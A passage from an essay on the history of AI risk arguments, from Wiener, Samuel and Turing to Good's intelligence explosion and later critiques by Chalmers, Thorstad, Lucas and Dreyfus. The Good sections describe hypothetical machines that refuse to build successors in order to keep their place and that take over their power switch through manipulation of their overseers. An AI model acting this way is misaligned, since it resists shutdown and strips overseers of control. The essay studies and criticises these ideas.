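Samuel worked for IBM from 1949 until 1966, and newspapers presented his dispute with Wiener partly as IBM's answer to a famous critic. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 page with the headline "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World".

IBM had been offering similar reassurance since the early 1950s, according to Ensmenger (2010) in *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*. He counts the romantic comedy *Desk Set* (1957) among the company's efforts to calm public fears of computers. IBM helped to sponsor the film and supplied equipment, operators and training. In the film, an efficiency expert installs a computer in a broadcasting company's reference library, and the librarians suspect that it will take their jobs. The machine turns out to be simpleminded. It goes haywire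 when a technician types "Curfew" instead of "Corfu", and someone repairs it with a bobby pin.

In IBM's archives, the historian Charles Yood found boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases about the fear of computers. He says in Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* that the business-machine industry ran a full-scale public relations campaign, including testimony before Congress, to persuade people that the "electronic brain" would not destroy jobs. *Man Vs. Machine* (2014) quotes Thomas Watson Jr., the head of IBM, as saying on 25 April 1960 that computers would never replace the need for creative thinking. Wiener's paper appeared eleven days later.

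IBM also advertised how much its machines could do. Wallace Eckert, who designed a computer for the company's Manhattan headquarters in 1948, boasted that it could calculate a century of the moon's positions in less than two years, a job that would take almost 55 years by hand. In 1955 TIME's *The Brain Builders* praised "IBM's electronic brains", and IBM did not distance itself from the article, whatever it thought of the phrase. According to History of Information, the company commissioned a reprint of the issue, and Watson wrote a letter to employees to go with it.

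Samuel's view that machines are very good at tasks but have no will of their own suited IBM, which wanted to impress customers without frightening them. That does not show that he wrote his reply for IBM's benefit. In 1981, long after he had moved to Stanford, he still thought that the danger did not come from machines having a will of their own.

In his 1962 paper, Samuel called artificial intelligence "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and expected it to reduce technological unemployment. Early evidence on layoffs supported him. Yood cites a 1961 government study of 20 companies that had installed large computers, which found that only nine of the 2,800 affected employees had lost their jobs. Yood calls the figure somewhat misleading, because some companies moved workers to other departments and counted on women leaving when they married or became pregnant.

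The argument that a machine only carries out human intentions also offers little comfort to people worried about their jobs. A librarian may fear what her employer intends to do with a computer, even if she doesn't think the computer has a will. Ensmenger points out that companies increasingly saw computers as tools of managerial control, and that many early computer consultants had been efficiency experts. Samuel wrote about the programmer's intentions, but the programmer, the owner and the people who work beside the machine may all want different things.

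When many people are involved, the result may be something none of them intended. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, quotes the microbiologist René Dubos, who held that technology cannot in theory escape human control but was in practice following a largely independent course. This view is compatible with everything Samuel said about individual machines.

### The machine as an instrument

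Halpern's *No Ghost in the Machine*, an essay in The American Scholar, defends a view of computers as instruments that is closer to Lovelace's than to Samuel's. It begins with her warning against exaggerated ideas of the Analytical Engine. Halpern credits the amazing feats of computers to the people who devise better algorithms. He argues that the computer itself still does only what people know how to order it to do, through elementary operations on bits. Each instruction must be translated into these operations before the machine can act on it, even though programming languages that resemble English make the machine seem to understand.

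Halpern is right that commands in something like English are no evidence that a machine understands. But he can't show that a machine lacks understanding just by describing its smallest operations, because one could also describe single brain cells passing on electrical impulses without mentioning understanding. He also addresses a different question from Samuel, who was mainly concerned with will and readily imagined programs that rewrote their own rules. An operator could not use either man's conclusion to predict whether a particular machine is about to do something harmful.

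The philosopher Mortimer Adler, in *The Challenge to the Computer* (reissued 2022), made a more limited claim than Samuel, who applied his principle to learning programs as well. Adler said that a completely programmed computer does only what its program determines, and he distinguished such computers from "robots", machines built to simulate learning, discovery and decision. This distinction is hard to draw, though, because Samuel's checkers program learned while running on an ordinary programmed computer.

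The instrument view is most convincing as a claim about responsibility. When a machine does harm, someone chose its goal, put it to use and decided how closely to watch it. This is true even if the machine learns or surprises its programmers, so people can't excuse themselves by blaming it. But the view is then no longer reassuring, because people can be fully responsible for a catastrophe.

People may also try to avoid the responsibility. David L. Johnson and Arthur L. Kobler shared Wiener's worry about this and about the speed of military systems, and added in *Science* that a computer's neat and decisive answers would make the temptation stronger. Burck thought this case was one-sided. He replied that experts were already studying the problem of speed, and that a company that let machines make its judgments would be vulnerable to smarter competitors. That is a fair answer for a company,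 which can lose some money and change its methods, but an army in a nuclear war may not get the chance to change its own.

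## Turing's and Good's case that machines will surpass people in general

Samuel thought people would have to understand thinking before they could build a machine that did much of it. Turing and Good saw ways around this. Turing proposed building a fairly simple machine and educating it, since a schoolteacher doesn't need to know how a child's brain works. Good pointed out that engineers might copy the structure of the brain without understanding it. If either method works, machines can become more capable while their builders' understanding lags behind, and there is no obvious reason for the machines to stop at their builders' level of ability. Both men expected machines to become generally superior to people, though Wiener's argument did not depend on this.

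### Turing's educated machine

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, Turing (1951) questioned the common belief that you cannot make a machine think for you. He wanted a machine whose output would deserve about as much attention as a human mind's. It would make mistakes and occasionally produce something new and interesting. Arriving at every truth eventually would not be enough, because a machine that prints all possible statements does that too. Such a machine prints about as many falsehoods as truths, so its output is worthless as a guide to what is true.

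Turing's machine would start out simple and become elaborate through experience. An engineer who taught it could cheat by choosing lessons that built a structure planned beforehand, which Turing considered almost as bad as hiding a man inside. He therefore gave the teaching to a schoolmaster who was not allowed to know the inner workings in detail. A mechanic could repair the machine, or return it to an earlier state and ask for the lessons again, but could not teach it. The machine would have no hands or feet, so it would converse by typewriter and spend most of its time on games such as chess and Go.

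The machine's memory would be a chronological list of every statement made to it or by it and every move it had played. It would also have what Turing called "indexes of experiences". One index might give the times each word had come up, and another the patterns of pieces that had occurred on a Go board. When the machine had to choose, it would look up the features of its present situation in the indexes, find what it had done in similar situations and see whether the result had been good or bad.

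The record will often be mixed. Suppose five earlier positions resemble the present one, and playing in the corner turned out well in three and badly in two. Turing thought a crude rule would do at first, such as taking the choice with the most votes in its favor, so the machine would play in the corner again. Much later in its education, it would use another index to investigate how well this rule had worked, and would replace it with a better one. By then it might also be recording parts of its own past configurations, so that it could look up how it had reached a decision as well as what it had decided.

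All of this requires the machine to tell a good outcome from a bad one. Turing gave the schoolmaster two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. Conditions that had regularly accompanied pleasure would become desirable in themselves, and the machine might come to find the schoolmaster's angry remarks so ominous that he no longer needed the pain key. Turing did not discuss how this could go wrong, but Wiener's purpose gap applies here. The schoolmaster presses the keys based on what he notices and likes, so a machine that learns to get the pleasure key pressed may not have learned what he meant to teach.

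Turing's last component was a tape of random 0s and 1s that the machine would use to make its choices. Suppose an experimenter overrides the tape and dictates ten choices that he thinks important. A machine using only its random tape has a one in two chance of matching each choice and a one in 1,024 chance of matching all ten, so about one unaided machine in a thousand should develop as far as the one he helped. Turing admitted that this estimate could not be exact, because nobody had a precise measure of development and the helped machine might also have been lucky in its other choices.

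This proposal about learning was detailed for its date, and it shows how a machine could acquire behavior that nobody had written into it. Turing didn't show how far such a machine would get or estimate how many lessons it would need.

### The last paragraph

Turing then assumed, "for the sake of argument", that such machines were possible, and spent one paragraph on the consequences. He expected great opposition from intellectuals who feared for their jobs. He thought they would probably be wrong, because they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. Once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should therefore expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

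Turing gave very little argument that machines would surpass humanity as a whole. The two advantages he named, that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, are advantages over a single person. Humanity as a whole does not die either, and people have long sharpened their wits in conversation and recorded the results in books. To show that machines would overtake everyone, Turing needed a reason to think they would learn faster than people do, or go on learning after people had stopped. He could have appealed to the speed of electronics, but he did not do so in that passage.

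The step from superior intelligence to control is even weaker, since the most intelligent people in a country don't usually run it. Butler had at least offered a mechanism, people's growing dependence on machines, but it works just as well with stupid machines, so it doesn't support the claim that superior intelligence leads to control.

Scholars have disagreed about how seriously Turing meant his claim that machines would surpass people. His biographer Andrew Hodges thought that an English sense of humor and the conventions of institutional science had muted his radical side, while another biographer, Jack Copeland, stressed his "impish, irreverent" wit. Other writers have portrayed him as a kind of Frankenstein. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, argues that these portraits either soften Turing's statements or caricature them, and reads the statements as satire with a serious purpose.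 In his view, Turing was mocking intellectuals who would sacrifice independent thought to keep their power, and genuinely believed that machines could one day overtake them.

Gonçalves supports this with Turing's other writings, where he finds the same argument every year from 1947 to 1951. In a second BBC talk, broadcast on 15 May 1951, Turing said that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than people do. He called this danger "remote but not astronomically remote". The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had attacked the idea of thinking machines in a public lecture in 1949, because he thought it would encourage harmful political dogmas and erode religious belief.

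Turing repeated the claim about intelligence, which makes it hard to dismiss as a joke. There is less evidence that he was serious about machines taking control. In the May talk he imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and the harm he described was humiliation. *Erewhon* is also an odd authority for a serious prediction, since Butler had told Darwin that the book's theory about machines was absurd. Turing may well have been serious that machines would surpass people but playful about their taking control. Reading the paragraph as serious doesn't add any premises to its argument.

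### Von Neumann's threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann had meanwhile been working on whether a machine can build another as complicated as itself, which bears on how machines could keep improving. Experience suggests that it can't. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts, and it seems a builder must contain both the whole plan of its product and the equipment to carry it out. If so, each generation of machines would be simpler than the last.

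Von Neumann thought this was true only of simple machines. In a 1948 passage that lukeprog quotes, he called complication at its lower levels "probably degenerative", but said that at a minimum level machines can reproduce themselves "or even construct higher entities". In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, he said that above a critical size the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex than itself.

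His design for a self-reproducing machine shows why the threshold exists. The machine has three working parts: a constructor that builds whatever a tape describes, a copier that duplicates tapes, and a control that operates the other two. Its tape describes all three. The control has the constructor build a second set of parts from the tape, then has the copier duplicate the tape, and puts the duplicate into the new machine. The copier duplicates the tape without following it as instructions, so the tape does not need to contain a description of itself, which would require an endless series of descriptions. If someone adds a description of a fourth part to the tape, the offspring will have that part and pass it on, so a machine can build something more complicated than itself.

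lukeprog considers the 1949 passage very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. It is close in form, but von Neumann was writing about complexity. A more complicated machine may be worse at everything. His construction also leaves open where the design for the fourth part comes from. An engineer might supply it, or a chance error in copying might produce it, as mutation does in living things. What Good added was a machine that works out the improvement for itself.

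### Good's argument from 1959 to 1965

Good first set out the idea of machines designing better machines at some length in a lecture in December 1958. IBM, which was then assuring the public that electronic brains were no threat, sponsored the lecture and printed it the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of it was about Rosenblatt's learning networks, but on the last page Good turned to machines that design better machines, and guessed that the first one good enough to start the process might cost $100 million. He wrote that the resulting "explosion" might lead to Utopia or "to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. It was one of the first technical papers to say that such machines might be a threat.

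In the lecture, Good also made a point about timing that he left out of the later versions. He suspected that no artificial brain would be really useful until it was near a critical size, so people would pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many excellent ones. He therefore thought it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

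In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good described how engineers might reach the starting point. He thought their main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They could then probably build a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and spending a small percentage more would take them to the level of the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. By an explosive development, Good meant one "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science".

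The lizard argument relies on the small difference between an ordinary baby and Newton. They have the same kind of brain, at nearly the same size, so whatever sets Newton apart can't add much to the cost of building a machine. *The Mind of the Machine* quotes Marvin Minsky, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who similarly thought it unreasonable to suppose that machines could become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop". This is persuasive in that the range of human ability does look like an arbitrary place for machines to stop. But it assumes that engineers who can build a baby's mind can also find out what made Newton different, which nobody knew.

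Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its usual form. His own version takes up only a few sentences, which one can set out like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
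4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's definition implies that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing machines, but not that anyone can build one. He gave separate reasons for thinking that people could. He expected the machine to be an enormous artificial neural network with many parts working at once, and he thought a teacher could instruct it by reward and punishment, much as Turing had proposed. He thought it more likely than not that one would be built before the end of the twentieth century.

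Good also answered the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since people could produce human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that a machine costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent. The important difference is that engineers can enlarge a machine, but parents can't choose to double the capacity of a child's brain.

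### The condition of docility

Writers who quote Good's "last invention" sentence often drop its final clause, which adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good was saying that people would not know how to control the machine and would have to ask it, but they would already need to trust its answer. A machine docile enough to give honest advice about its own control is already largely under control, while one that isn't may give advice that serves its own ends. People therefore need some control over the machine before its advice can help them gain more.

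Good's 1959 instruction to give the machines the aim of serving human beings has to come first, and it faces the purpose gap. In an explosion, where each machine designs the next, the aim also has to survive every redesign, and after a few generations nobody may be able to read the designs to check that it has. Good remarked that later machines would follow principles he could not guess, and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge later extended this idea into a claim about the whole future.

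In 1962, Good considered that a selfish machine might refuse to design a better one because it did not want to lose its place. He thought people could solve this by letting the machine improve itself, for example by growing larger. The intelligence explosion would then continue, but this solution also rewards the selfishness that makes the machine hard to control. He was less worried about rivalry between countries. If America and Russia each built a machine, he expected the two machines to meet at a summit conference and decide to join into one, which he called a possible route to world government. His tone is light, as it often is, but he did propose that a single machine should eventually operate under the United Nations.

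### Why survival was supposed to depend on it

Good's 1965 paper opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He did not follow this with an argument. He later wrote that such a machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that machines might solve the social problems they created as well as those made "by microbes and men".

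Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, connects the sentence with the nuclear arms race and Good's war work. Good used early electronic computing machines at Bletchley Park to help defeat Germany, and Barrat suggests that he hoped machines could save the world again. This is a reasonable guess about Good's state of mind, but as an argument it would need more support, since a new and very powerful machine could just as easily have made the Cold War more dangerous.

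Good tried to put a price on the machine. He started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and proposed that the machine would be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He doubted that anyone would invest more than a "millikeynes", or 100 million pounds. That is a billionth of a megakeynes, so on these figures the investment would break even at one chance in a billion of success.

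But Good also wrote that the sign of the value was uncertain, which undermines the calculation. Suppose that a machine that serves people is worth plus one megakeynes and one that destroys them is worth minus one. The project is then worth funding only if the good outcome is more likely than the bad one, and the cost hardly matters. Good's figures could justify spending almost anything to find out which outcome to expect, but they can't justify hurrying to build the machine, which he recommends in his opening sentence.

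### The power switch and Good's change of mind

By 1970 Good was giving more space to the dangers. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he proposed an association to deal with them. He also explained, in a passage that lukeprog reprints, why people could not rely on switching off the power, the remedy Turing had mentioned in 1951.

Good's machine at first leaves the switch to human operators, but it recommends who they should be and that they be paid well. It picks older men who aren't worried about losing their jobs, and later replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

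In Wiener's examples, people fail to stop a machine because they find out too late. Good adds a case in which the machine gradually changes who controls the switch and what those people want, while every decision formally remains theirs. His story depends on people taking the machine's advice, but they would have built it for that purpose. It also assumes that the machine would rather stay on, which Good did not explain. One possible explanation is that a machine can't carry out most tasks while switched off, so it could have a reason to stay on even without fearing death. Samuel's point that machines have no will of their own would then not rule out the danger.

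Good reportedly became more pessimistic in old age. Barrat writes that when Good received an award from the IEEE Computer Society in 1998, he wrote a biographical note in the third person, which nobody read out at the ceremony. His longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave Barrat a copy. In the passage Barrat quotes, Good recalls his 1965 sentence about survival and says that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He called people lemmings and thought they could not stop the machines from taking over, because of international competition.

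The evidence that Good changed his mind is one document, known through Barrat's quotation of it, and Pendleton's recollection. The quotation is specific and sounds like Good, so there is no strong reason to doubt it. It is narrower than Pendleton's summary that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. Nothing in the quoted words suggests that he had stopped expecting one, only that he had changed his mind about how it would end. Even this was a shift of emphasis, because he had named extermination as a possibility in 1959. The clearest reversal concerns rival nations, whose machines he had expected in 1962 to merge at a summit.

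### From better machines to an explosion

Good's third step implies that machines will keep improving without end, as long as a better machine is always a better designer of machines. Suppose that the first ultraintelligent machine is the best that people can design. It is a better designer than they are, so its own best design should be better than it is. If that second machine is also a better designer than the first, its best design will be better again, and the same reasoning applies to the third.

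It doesn't follow that improvement is large or fast. For example, the first machine might have an ability of 100 on some invented scale, and its successor might gain 10 points. Each later gain might be 1.5 times the previous one in one case and half the previous one in another.

| Generations of redesign | Ability if each gain is 1.5 times the last | Ability if each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
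| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 125 | 115 |
| 3 | 147.5 | 117.5 |
| 5 | 231.9 | 119.4 |
| 10 | 1,233 | 119.98 |
| 20 | 66,585 | just under 120 |

The total gain after *n* generations is 10 × (*rⁿ* − 1) / (*r* − 1), where *r* is the ratio of each gain to the one before. If *r* is 1.5, the total grows without limit. If *r* is one half, the total approaches 20, and no machine ever reaches 120. In both columns every machine designs a better one, as Good said, so his premises are consistent with both outcomes and don't justify the word "unquestionably".

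But convergence doesn't guarantee safety, because machines could leave people far behind even as their gains shrank. If the first gain were 1,000 points instead of 10, and each later gain were half the one before, the machines' ability would still approach 2,100, or 21 times its starting level.

The time each redesign takes matters as much as the size of the gains. Suppose each gain is 50% larger than the last, but the first design takes one year and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. The tenth redesign is then finished after 1,023 years. Ability still grows without limit, but more and more slowly, so this is not an explosion. If instead every gain is only 10 points but each design takes half as long as the last, the total time in years is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds two. In theory, the machines would pass through infinitely many generations within two years,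 though in practice something, such as the time needed to build anything at all, would interrupt them.

In a note to the 1962 chapter, Good wondered whether a brain with more than a certain number of neurons would run into insuperable problems of organization, as businesses and countries do when they grow too large. He also considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave specially bred human geniuses as the main hope for science, but he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. By 1965 he no longer included these doubts alongside his main argument.

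### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers reformulated the argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI" for machines of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He qualified each premise with "absent defeaters", meaning unless something such as a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest prevents it.

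Chalmers based the second premise on what he called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, but writing or training programs may well be. Good had assumed an extendible method in his reply to Bowden without saying so. For the third premise, Chalmers relied on a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If ability starts at 100 and each machine designs a successor 10 percent more capable than itself, the gains are 10, 11, 12.1 and so on. Each gain is 1.1 times the last, so ability grows without limit.

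Good therefore needed to assume the thesis, but did not state it. Chalmers supported it by observing that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. Turing's brain differed only a little from an average one, but Turing helped to invent the computer. This example is weaker than it looks, because Turing worked when computing had many easy discoveries left to make. A second Turing working on the same problems fifty years later would have found fewer.

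Chalmers's timeline is also longer than Good's. He allowed centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step, so someone could accept his whole argument and still expect people to have a lifetime to adjust.

### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, another philosopher, argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that Chalmers and others had not adequately supported the claim that growth would be sustained and accelerating. Part of his case is that research has diminishing returns, because good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. He cited an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

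A defender of Good can reply that chip density kept doubling anyway, because the number of researchers rose. Machines that do research could serve as the extra researchers. Whether this is enough depends on whether their ability grows faster than the difficulty of designing the next generation. Suppose that each new generation is twice as hard to design as the last. If each machine works three times as fast as its predecessor, the next design takes two-thirds as long, and progress speeds up. If it works only one and a half times as fast, the next design takes a third longer, and progress slows down. The chip figures show that difficulty rises steeply, but because people designed those chips, they can't show how steeply ability would rise in machines that design their successors.

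Thorstad also pointed to bottlenecks. Suppose machines take over nine-tenths of the work of designing a successor and finish it instantly. The remaining tenth, which might include running experiments or building factories, still takes as long as before, so the whole job goes at most ten times faster. This is a strong objection to unlimited acceleration, though a tenfold increase in the speed of research would still be enormous. Machines might also find ways to shorten the slow tenth, but the argument for unlimited acceleration then depends on their doing so for each new bottleneck.

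He added that growth must eventually run into physical limits on resources. This is true, and in the long run it rules out the first column of the table. It is less useful for predicting what happens to people, because the limit could be slightly above human intelligence or far above it.

Another of his objections is that computing power grew exponentially over several decades, while performance at tasks such as chess rose along something closer to a straight line. But whether growth looks like a straight line depends on the scale. In the Elo system for rating chess players, every 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so steady gains in rating mean exponential gains in the odds. General intelligence has no agreed scale, so it isn't clear whether a given series of machines is improving linearly or exponentially.

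These objections don't prove that machines will level off. Thorstad's main claim was that those who predict the explosion bear the burden of proof, and he is right, because Good said it would "unquestionably" happen but left much of the case unargued. Evidence that machines are doing a growing share of the work of designing machines would meet only part of that burden. It would show that the process Good described had begun, but a laboratory could hand over nearly all of its design work and still see each generation improve by less than the one before. To tell whether that was happening or an explosion was under way, someone would have to compare successive gains, how long each one took, and how much human help and computing power it required.

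## The case that machines will not match human intelligence

Good worried about how an intelligence explosion would end. Some of his contemporaries did not, because they thought nobody would ever build the machine that would start one. Their arguments would not have reassured Wiener, because the bottle factory in his example ruins its owner without being intelligent. But if the arguments are sound, machines will never reach general superiority, or will reach it only after engineers invent a completely different kind of computer.

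### Taube on rules and meaning

Mortimer Taube was an information scientist who devised new ways of indexing technical reports. Taube (1961), in *Computers and Common Sense*, examined the evidence that machines could translate languages, make decisions, or learn in the same sense as people do, or that they ever would. He subtitled the book "The Myth of Thinking Machines". His argument about translation goes roughly like this:

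1. A computer manipulates symbols by explicit rules, and the rules refer only to the form of the symbols.
2. A translation has to preserve meaning, and two sentences can mean the same thing without sharing any form that a rule could pick out.
3. So a computer can replace words with other words, but it can't translate.

Taube also complained that enthusiasts described what a machine would do once the outstanding problems were solved, and then wrote as if they were already solved. This was a fair criticism in 1961. *Mortimer Taube's Critique of AI* (Bardi, 2024) connects Taube's book with wider debates in the history and philosophy of science.

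The argument about translation is weaker, because its conclusion doesn't follow. An adding machine works only on the form of digits, without any concept of quantity, yet its sums are correct. Rules about form can therefore preserve meaning without referring to it, and whether anyone can find such rules for a language is a matter for experiment. Today's translation programs only do arithmetic on numbers that stand for pieces of text, and they usually preserve the meaning. One can still argue that they don't understand what they translate, but that is a different claim from saying that they can't translate.

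### Lucas and Gödel's theorem

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) tried to prove that every possible machine has a limit. He relied on a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system consists of starting assumptions and fixed rules for deriving formulas from them. It is consistent if nobody can derive both a formula and its denial.

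Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system that can do simple arithmetic, a formula that amounts to "This formula cannot be proved in this system." If the system could prove the formula, it could also prove that the proof exists, because checking a proof takes only simple arithmetic. But the existence of a proof contradicts the formula, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove the formula, which means the formula is true.

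Lucas applied this to minds as follows:

1. A machine has a definite number of kinds of operation and of built-in assumptions, so whatever it can produce as true corresponds to what some formal system can prove.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a Gödel formula that it can't produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this formula is true.
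4. So, whichever machine anyone names, a mind can do something that the machine can't.
5. So no machine is a complete model of the mind.

An engineer might add the missing formula to the machine's assumptions, but this produces a second machine with its own Gödel formula. Lucas also considered a machine that keeps adding such formulas forever. He replied that the machine has to generate them by some finite rule, and that a mind can take that rule into account and find a formula the improved machine still can't prove.

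Turing had discussed this objection in 1950, and Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, recalled writing after that discussion. Turing accepted Gödel's theorem but pointed out that people often give wrong answers too. He also thought that catching out one machine was only a "petty triumph", since another machine might answer correctly. Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior, so even one trivial difference would settle the question.

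With this reply Lucas conceded nearly everything that matters to a forecast. He allowed that a machine might do better than a human mind "in nearly all respects", and admitted that the question it can't answer is a niggling one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes that, if he is right, no machine can have the same cognitive abilities as a person. But his conclusion is consistent with a machine that outdoes everyone at science, strategy and persuasion and fails only on its own Gödel formula. That machine would narrowly fall short of Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which must surpass people at every intellectual activity, but people would have as much reason to worry about it as about one that met the definition.

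The third step is also doubtful. Gödel's reasoning shows only that the formula is true *if* the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that the formula is true, the person has to know that the machine is consistent. Lucas conceded that there is no absolute proof of this, and that one can only examine the machine to see whether it appears consistent. That might be possible for a short list of rules, but nobody could do it for a machine whose behavior depends on billions of stored numbers.

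The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines, to which the theorem would not apply. Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are mistakes, like a machine's occasional malfunctions, and that people withdraw them when they notice them. This is true of most people most of the time. But if people make such mistakes, the person judging the machine can also be wrong about whether it is consistent, so Turing's point about fallibility applies here too.

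In *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a reply to Lucas, C. H. Whiteley called Lucas's argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". Whiteley pointed out that there are also true sentences Lucas cannot consistently assert, such as "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everyone else can see that it is true, but nobody would conclude from this that they have a kind of mind Lucas lacks.

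Turing had compared minds to a nuclear pile, in which little happens below a critical size and a great deal happens above it. At the end of his paper, Lucas also conceded that a sufficiently complicated machine might become unpredictable even in principle, and might begin to have a mind of its own. He would then no longer call it a machine, and would say that people had found a second way of making minds. So engineers could build what Turing and Good expected without refuting Lucas, and on his account nobody could predict what it would do from how they had built it.

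### Armer's many dimensions

Paul Armer, a RAND researcher surveying attitudes to computers in 1963, thought many of the arguments against intelligent machines were bad. In *Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines* he proposed treating intelligence as a continuum with many dimensions. Machines were already ahead of people on some of these, such as speed and accuracy in arithmetic, but had barely started on others.

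One bad argument in Armer's catalogue is that a machine isn't intelligent until it can compose like Mozart. Hardly any human would pass this test. Armer wanted critics to name a clearly defined task that only people could do so far, so that everyone could see whether machines later managed it. He granted that machines might have an upper limit, but he saw no evidence that they were close to it.

This was a sensible way to discuss the subject, and it fits the distinction between task superiority and general superiority. It is less convenient for optimists, because if intelligence has many dimensions, rapid progress on one is little evidence of progress on the others.

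### Dreyfus on what people do without rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this complaint in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a paper for Armer's employer, RAND. He compared researchers to a man who climbs a tree and claims to have made progress toward the moon. He attacked the predictions of Simon and Newell, and argued that work on games, problem solving and translation had begun with easy successes and then stagnated. For example, five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years and had mainly learned how complicated language is. Pattern recognition, the fourth branch he looked at, had been difficult from the start.

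Dreyfus attributed the stagnation to three things that people do and, in his view, digital computers can't. The first is fringe consciousness, or taking account of things without focusing on them. He quoted a chess player who thought aloud while choosing a move. The player noticed that his opponent's rook was undefended, without checking every piece in turn, and only then began to work through possible moves. Dreyfus thought that cues from all over the board, at the edge of the player's attention, had made one part of it look promising.

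Newell and Simon thought that the player had searched unconsciously. Dreyfus asked why, if this unconscious search was so fast and accurate, the player would stop it and continue slowly and consciously. One answer is that a process can be good at suggesting moves but bad at checking them. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, divided the work in roughly this way. A network that had learned from earlier games picked out promising moves, and a search then worked through their consequences. Dreyfus had described this division of labor well, but AlphaGo did both parts on digital computers.

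People can also tell the essential features of a problem from the accidental ones. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had written a program that planned its solutions to logic problems. It used twelve operations, and before it ran they had classed eight as essential and four as inessential. Dreyfus pointed out that this sorting was the part that took insight, and that people had done it. Another program given the job would need its own way of telling what was essential, and so on without end.

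Dreyfus's third ability, tolerance of ambiguity, is using words only as precisely as the situation requires. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at a bomb test, and neither needs an exact distance. Dreyfus also borrowed an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a machine translation researcher who had become pessimistic about the field. In the example, Little John looks for his toy box and finds it, and readers must interpret the sentence "The box was in the pen." They know at once that the pen is a playpen, because they know how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel thought that no program could work this out, because it would need a universal encyclopedia, and the facts that people know are in a sense infinite.

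From these cases Dreyfus built a general argument:

1. A digital computer can deal only with definite, separate pieces of information.
2. In everyday life there is no limit to the facts that might matter, and the meaning of each depends on the others.
3. A program that checks every possible fact will never finish, and one that leaves some out will sometimes miss the one that matters.
4. People escape this choice because they can keep the facts at the edge of attention and leave them partly undefined.
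5. So digital computers can't match people in everyday activities.

He used the example of betting on horses. A machine could do well using the horse's age, jockey and past results, but the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just quarreled with the owner.

Dreyfus did not expect computers to fail at everything. He divided intelligent activity into four areas.

| Area | Examples | What he expected of digital computers |
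|---|---|---|
| Association | Learning nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Success |
| Simple formal problems | Tic-tac-toe, checkers | Success |
| Complex formal problems | Chess, Go | Success to a small extent |
| Non-formal activity | Riddles, translation between natural languages, recognizing distorted patterns | Failure |

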